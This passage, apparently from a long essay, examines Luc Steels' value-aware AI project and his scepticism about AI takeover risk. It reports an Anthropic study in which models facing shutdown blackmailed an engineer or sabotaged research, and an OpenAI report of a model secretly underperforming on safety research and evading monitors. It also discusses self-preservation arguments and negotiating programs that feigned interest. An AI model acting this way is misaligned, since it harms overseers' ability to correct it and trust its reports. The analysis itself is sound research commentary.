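There is no published evidence that VALAWAI's medical tool has guided the treatment of a real patient. The interview on DeepSync says that "Hospitals are already using prototypes to support decision-making", but that sentence is the interviewer's, not Steels', and the project's own documents don't support it. VALAWAI's *Patient Treatment UI*, the manual for the screen that doctors would see, describes a demonstration with simulated patients that is "not intended for actual clinical use". According to CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, the official report to March 2025, the partners were still setting up their experiments. Sierra calls the applications proofs of concept, and the European Innovation Council lists validation in real-world settings among the next steps. Doctors at two Barcelona hospitals helped to develop the tool, which may be what the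 interviewer meant.

The work on social robots is also at an early stage. By March 2025 the team had reported six conversations with a Furhat, a robot head, that could use images from its camera. In *Values in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme describe a review of two decades of research, in which they found 26 recurring concerns and grouped them under eight values, including privacy and dignity. They also describe a focus group on robots at home, whose participants were 15 to 29 years old and mostly wanted a robot to do the housework. Steels presents the robots as companions for the elderly, so the focus group left out their intended users.

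Abbo and Belpaeme plan to put a language model in C2, the level that holds the values. They admit that such models often lack a transparent or verifiable reasoning process, and they are considering the formal model of Sierra and colleagues as an alternative. Until they settle this, the component meant to justify the robot's behaviour is also the hardest to inspect. At the 2025 Architecture Biennale in Venice, Steels himself exhibited a robot that talks through a language model (VUB, 2025).

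The social media work has produced the most findings. Prevedello, Gravino and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, analysed tweets from Italian news outlets and political organisations, which accounted for about 95% of online engagement from 2018 to 2022. They looked for five pairs of moral themes, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal. A neural network labelled the tweets very accurately, but only on topics it had seen in training. A second method, which analyses how a sentence frames events, also worked on new topics. It produced few false positives but missed many moral themes. The two methods have the strengths and weaknesses that Steels attributes to data-driven and knowledge-based AI respectively, and neither is good enough alone.

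According to the report on CORDIS, the moral labels separated viewpoints on immigration more finely. As of February 2025, the partners planned to build a browser plug-in that would use the labels to recommend posts from the other side that have a good chance of being well received.

### Can a language model be value-aware?

Steels argued in 2024 that a model like ChatGPT absorbs the values of the people whose writing it learned from. He wrote that the developer can influence these values only through "the selection of the data". This claim was too strong even then, because developers were already rewarding models for the answers that people preferred.

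*Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, provides a much better test of his claim. It studies how Anthropic's language model, Claude, behaves in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds emails about the engineer's affair. Some models blackmail the engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over this scenario and two others, about sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

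The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advises a person with an ethical dilemma worked equally well with far less text, and that model also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. The rate of blackmail dropped from 65% to 19%.

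*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) supports the main finding on a smaller scale. It found that small language models generalised a behaviour better if their training included the reason for it.

Anthropic wrote down the values first and then generated stories and example conversations to teach them. Steels could correctly reply that these are data too, but he was worried that a model would pick up its values by accident, and this method teaches them deliberately. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) goes further, with a method that trains a model to reason from whatever written principles it receives at the time of use. A hospital and a bank could then give the same model different principles without retraining it.

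Whether such a model is value-aware depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Steels asks for a formal representation that determines behaviour. Claude's constitution is explicit, but it is written in ordinary language, which he considers too vague and incomplete for this purpose. Training then spreads the constitution's influence across the model's parameters, where nobody can locate "honesty" and check that the model used it.

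Sierra's three conditions are easier to meet. A model that has learned the constitution can recall it and use it to explain its choices, which meets the conditions of access and expression. Coherence is more doubtful, because Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe. The gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. They also concede that their tests cover only certain scenarios and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

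Training on reasons has made Claude better aligned, at least on these tests, but not value-aware in Steels's sense. A model that reads its principles at the time of use comes closer, because anyone can inspect and change the text, but the text may not determine its answers. By the same standard, a VALAWAI robot with a language model in C2 would not be value-aware either. Good behaviour is enough for the engineer in the blackmail scenario, but the blocked user needs the real reason he was blocked, and neither training on reasons nor reading principles at the time of use can yet guarantee that he gets it.

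### Whose values?

Steels ended his paper with warnings about his own programme. He thought the biggest danger was an increase in technocratic control, which he already considered a serious problem. Values can also persist after the conditions that justified them have gone. He noted that parliaments deliberately leave laws somewhat ambiguous so that courts can adapt them to new circumstances and unusual cases. He did not want value-aware AI rushed into real-world use until designers could preserve this flexibility and protect privacy and self-determination.

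In the paper, Steels objects to norms in ordinary language because they are vague, but then praises the law for being vague. A formal representation makes a rule easier to check and explain by removing some of the room for judgement that he wants to keep. His best answer is that today's systems are worse, because their values are hidden and their owners can change them on a whim.

The medical tool could gain some control over doctors' decisions. Steels told DeepSync that it would help doctors weigh their options, not replace them. But in Sierra's description, C2 can block an action that conflicts with the ethical principles before the doctor sees it. The protocol algorithm of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues makes one of the remaining actions obligatory for each type of patient. The protocol would treat two patients with the same illness alike, even if they wanted different things, unless its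 description of a patient included those wishes.

Sierra insists that engineers in Silicon Valley must not settle these questions alone, and that the values should come from a consensus among the people who use the technology or are affected by it. Neither Anthropic nor VALAWAI has met that standard. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the philosopher Amanda Askell is the main author of Claude's current constitution and drew on the views of AI researchers. Clinicians supply the ratings for the Barcelona algorithm, so the software learns what they mean by autonomy, which might differ from what patients mean.

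Even after a proper consultation, the answers would still need combining. The simplest method Sierra and colleagues suggest is averaging. If nine people mildly like a norm (0.2 each) and one finds it intolerable (−1), the group's score is still positive, at 0.08. A system that reported only that score would classify the norm as aligned with the group's values, and the tenth person could not tell whether the system had counted her objection.

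## Steels' view of AI's dangers and the existential-risk view

A hospital program that overlooks a patient's objection may still be working exactly as its designers intended. Some researchers fear that more advanced AI could escape its designers' control. They use the term "existential risk" for the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Steels gave this idea little credit in 2018, but in 2023 he signed an open letter that took it seriously.

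### "Far-fetched"

In *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence*, Steels and López de Mántaras noted that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, among many others, saw a takeover by self-copying, self-improving machines as the main risk of AI. "To researchers in the field this risk seems far-fetched," they wrote. They were more worried about dangers that already existed. Social media algorithms were helping to spread falsehoods and polarise politics. Opaque systems were making biased decisions about jobs and parole. Self-driving cars were putting lives at risk, and autonomous weapons could start an arms race or make it easier to resort to violence.

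The press release *Guiding the smart growth of artificial intelligence* (2018) is a little softer, saying that the fear "may seem far-fetched" and that some anxiety about progress is "necessary and justifiable".

Steels lectured on AI and war in Barcelona in November 2015. In the announcement, the CCCB's *Artificial Intelligence for War or Peace?*, the organisers warned against losing control over decisions and letting the military industry take charge of the technology. Their wording may not reflect Steels' own views.

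The 2018 paper gives no argument for the word "far-fetched". It lists *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, in its references but never discusses it. Steels came closer to giving reasons in two interviews. In the first, with the magazine Jot Down in about 2015 and also titled *Luc Steels*, he said that people who expect humanoids to take over within ten or twenty years ignore the problem of meaning. He gave the example of translation software, which matched fragments of text without understanding what they meant.

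In the other *Luc Steels* interview, from about 2017, he said that people interpret AI through ideas that are, or used to be, religious. They talk about uploading minds and living forever, and they imagine a software agent as a kind of angel, and then a devil as well. This interested him so much that he wrote an opera about it instead of a paper. These religious ideas may explain why stories of machine takeover appeal to people, but they don't show that the stories are wrong.

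He also predicted in that interview that AI systems will at some point become too complex to learn from humans or for anyone to engineer, and that researchers will have to switch to systems that develop themselves. Steels was looking forward to this. The prediction is hard to reconcile with "far-fetched". He did not explain how people would control a system they could no longer engineer, which is much of what worries those who hold the existential-risk view.

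### The programs that learned to bluff

Steels and López de Mántaras also warned against "the old AI disease" of reading too much into a program's behaviour. A program can appear to deceive someone without having that goal. Their example was the Facebook negotiation experiment, in which one program mostly repeated the words "to me". The Sun compared the episode to the plot of *The Terminator*, in which a machine becomes self-aware and goes to war with humanity.

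They were right to dismiss the scare about two programs inventing a new code. Steels had spent decades studying how artificial agents invent words, and he knew that such a code is interesting but not sinister.

The experiment had another result, which the 2018 paper leaves out. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues describe programs that had to divide books, hats and balls between them. Each item was worth a different number of points to each program. Some programs asked for an item that was worthless to them so that they could give it up later as a concession. Suppose a hat is worth eight points to a program and a ball is worth nothing. The program can demand both and then give up the ball, so that it gets the hat and appears generous. Lewis and colleagues called this deceit and pointed out that nobody had designed it.

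Steels could fairly object to calling this deception, since the program may have had no aim beyond scoring points. But the other negotiator gets a worse deal either way. Whether a program intends to deceive matters much less for judging whether it is safe to negotiate with than for understanding what kind of mind it has.

The two authors thought that scare stories and inflated expectations would "without doubt" bring a new AI winter, a period in which interest and funding collapse, unless people communicated more carefully. The media did not become more careful, but no winter came. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and quickly gained millions of users, and EU funding for AI is now far larger than in 2018. Steels still expects a period of disappointment, and one may eventually come. The forecast is hard to disprove because it has no date, but it has not come true in eight years.

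### An argument that doesn't need consciousness

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, breaks the risk into four statements. As Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets them out, they amount to this:

- **A:** Developers learn how to build AI that is powerful enough to be extremely dangerous.
- **B:** Somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe on purpose.
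- **C:** Nobody intends a catastrophe, but the AI acquires a strong goal of preserving itself, or subgoals of its own that would be catastrophic if it achieved them.
- **D:** Existing defences protect us anyway.

B and C assume that A has happened, and D assumes A and at least one of the other two. The risk is then approximately:

**P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))**

The bracketed term is the probability that B or C, or both, will happen. Bengio asks readers to put in their own numbers. With 50% for A, 10% each for B and C, and 80% for D, the result is 0.5 × 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.019, or about 2%. These figures are only an illustration, but the formula helps locate disagreements. Anyone who finds the risk far-fetched has to believe that A is very unlikely, that B and C are both very unlikely, or that D is almost certain. Steels's point about meaning is a reason for doubting A.

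C sounds the most like science fiction. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains it with the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent being switched off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Money and computing power are also useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might try to acquire them whatever its task. Bostrom adds that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not automatically care about people.

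None of this requires consciousness, just as a chess program can protect its king without feeling fear. It doesn't require human-like understanding either. The system only has to predict which actions lead to its goal. This is still difficult, because to stop people from switching it off, the system would have to predict their behavior very well. Steels's objection would be a good one if such prediction required understanding in his sense, but the progress of language models since 2022 makes this harder to believe.

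Russell's coffee robot example also has a weakness. The robot pursues its goal whatever the consequences, but developers could try to build systems that do limited tasks and don't resist being switched off. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces something like the coffee robot.

Steels's recent public work has mostly concerned consciousness. In *Am I a Strange Loop?*, the announcement of a talk in Rome, Steels (2026) wrote that his talking robot had not reached the richness of human intelligence and consciousness, and that "perhaps they never will." He may be right, but a machine could lack that richness and still be better than people at planning, persuasion or hacking.

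### Which danger comes first?

| | Steels and López de Mántaras (2018) | Existential-risk view |
|---|---|---|
| **Most urgent harm** | Harm from systems already in use | A later catastrophe that may be irreversible |
| **Main cause** | People using limited systems too early, badly or maliciously | Very capable systems with the wrong goals, or in the wrong hands |
| **Evidence** | Cases of actual harm | Arguments about future systems and tests on current ones |
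| **Remedy** | Explanations, certification, clear human responsibility | Safety research, and limits on building stronger systems until they are safe |

Steels mostly worries that people give AI jobs it is not intelligent enough to do, while Bengio and Russell worry about what happens when AI is intelligent enough to do them. These concerns are compatible, because the same system could be excellent at hacking and terrible at judging who deserves parole.

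The two sides disagree more seriously about what to do before there is evidence of actual harm. Steels and López de Mántaras wrote that the ultimate responsibility always lies with humans, who should be held accountable. Accountability works for a refused loan, because the applicant can appeal and the bank can pay compensation, but it is no use after an extinction. People who take existential risk seriously therefore want to act on a small probability. If the 2% above were a probability of extinction, it would correspond to about 160 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. However, the 2% came from numbers anyone could have chosen differently, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is compatible with both views.

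Both sides want limits on what autonomous systems may do, and both want independent testing, so they agree on more than the word "far-fetched" suggests. Steels and López de Mántaras discussed limiting autonomy through legal rules for developers and moral rules inside the system. They conceded that neither can ever rule out malicious use, which is Bengio's statement B.

The two views differ on when AI systems should be tested. The Barcelona Declaration called for validation before widespread use, which assumes that a laboratory can safely build a system and then examine it. If a system could do serious damage during training or testing, validating it just before widespread use would be too late.

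### The letter Steels signed

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. One of its questions was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

The IT magazine Computable named Steels as one of the letter's signatories. A copy of the list, Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), has him at number 90 and López de Mántaras at number 31, and also includes Sierra and Geffner. Steels and López de Mántaras had both called the risk far-fetched on behalf of their field, but they signed a letter that treats it as a reason to stop.

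Steels doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he signed the letter, and his signature does not prove that he had changed his mind. The letter also mentions propaganda, lost jobs and "unpredictable black-box models", and it asks for watermarks, certification and liability for harm, much of which he had wanted since 2017. In a talk in Morocco a month earlier, he stressed that developers should consider the fundamental problems before releasing AI, according to Aboulazm (2023) in *Luc Steels, Promises and Limitations of Contemporary AI*. That concern alone could have been enough for him to sign.

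Other researchers rejected this mixture of concerns. Four experts cited in the letter objected to it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, complained that the letter ignored existing harms, which is very close to what Steels had written in 2018. The laboratories did not pause, and The Decoder concluded that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

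In September 2025 Steels organised a symposium in Venice on whether robots will be self-aware. The programme, Ca' Foscari University of Venice's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Consciousness* (2025), includes the question of whether such robots can be trusted, "or will they inevitably start scheming against us?" This is a question for a public event, and is weak evidence of how he would answer it. His last published argument about a machine takeover is still the one from 2018.

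### What AI researchers think

The claim that researchers found the risk far-fetched was already doubtful when Steels and López de Mántaras made it. In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median respondent gave a 5% probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. About 70% thought Russell's argument raised at least a moderately important problem.

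But 63% also said that working on this problem was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. So most of the field did have other priorities, as Steels and López de Mántaras claimed, though they were wrong that the field found the risk far-fetched.

The median was still 5% in the surveys of 2022 and 2023. *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group PauseAI, instead gives researchers' average estimate as 14%. That is the mean from 2022, which a minority with very high estimates pulled up. But the median doesn't show how many researchers are seriously worried. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

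These numbers do not measure the risk. In the 2022 survey, one group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment for any reason was 5%. Another group's median estimate that this would happen specifically because people fail to control AI was 10%, even though the first probability includes the second and so cannot be lower. The groups were different and fairly small, so the inconsistency may be due to chance, but it suggests that the respondents were guessing. Most of the researchers invited to these surveys also did not respond.

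Open letters are a worse guide, because only people who already agree sign them. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 1,370 people signed a reply that described AI as "not an existential threat to humanity", according to Fortune (2023). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, called such fears "preposterous" in TIME's *Yann LeCun*.

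In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People can want such tools without expecting extinction, but the contrast Steels and López de Mántaras drew in 2018 between worried celebrities and calm researchers no longer holds.

### A model that held back

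OpenAI's report on its own model, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), is a much harder case for the 2018 warning about deception than the Facebook programs. OpenAI said its staff had seen the model, GPT-6 Astra, abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. The company compared the model's work on matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. It reported that the model completed about 10% of the graded items with the safety framing and about 16% with the capability framing, and did not disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

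OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. For many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, the company thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. It also acknowledged that its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause.

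Steels's warning still applies to how people describe this result, because the scores alone do not show that the model intended to deceive anyone. But OpenAI measured a difference between matched tasks, which is firmer evidence than an interpretation of a strange conversation. Whatever was going on inside the model, a company that uses such a model to test the safety of its next one could get poor work without noticing.

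OpenAI's findings support one part of the existential-risk argument, that training can produce hidden behaviour which nobody asked for and overseers miss. They do not show a model trying to preserve itself or gain power. Anthropic's blackmail tests come closer, since the model faced a shutdown, but the researchers had invented the situation to encourage blackmail.

### Harm from systems in use

One piece of evidence for Steels's own priorities is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path properly. The designers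 had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator who was supposed to supervise the car had been looking at her phone.

This is almost exactly the kind of failure Steels describes. The car killed someone without having goals of its own, and a person watching the road would have understood at once that a woman was crossing it. The case also shows why he wanted clear rules on responsibility. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, which had designed the software and chosen to test it on a public road.

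The Dutch benefits scandal affected far more people. The tax agency's risk model used nationality as an indicator, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the agency for this in 2021. The government had resigned over the wider scandal that January. Officials made the damage much worse by demanding ruinous repayments.

The evidence is weaker for polarisation, the first danger on the 2018 list. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant effect on polarisation. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how prominently hostile political posts appeared in people's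 X feeds for ten days. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The posts an algorithm promotes can therefore affect how people feel about their opponents, but neither experiment supports blaming algorithms for most political division.
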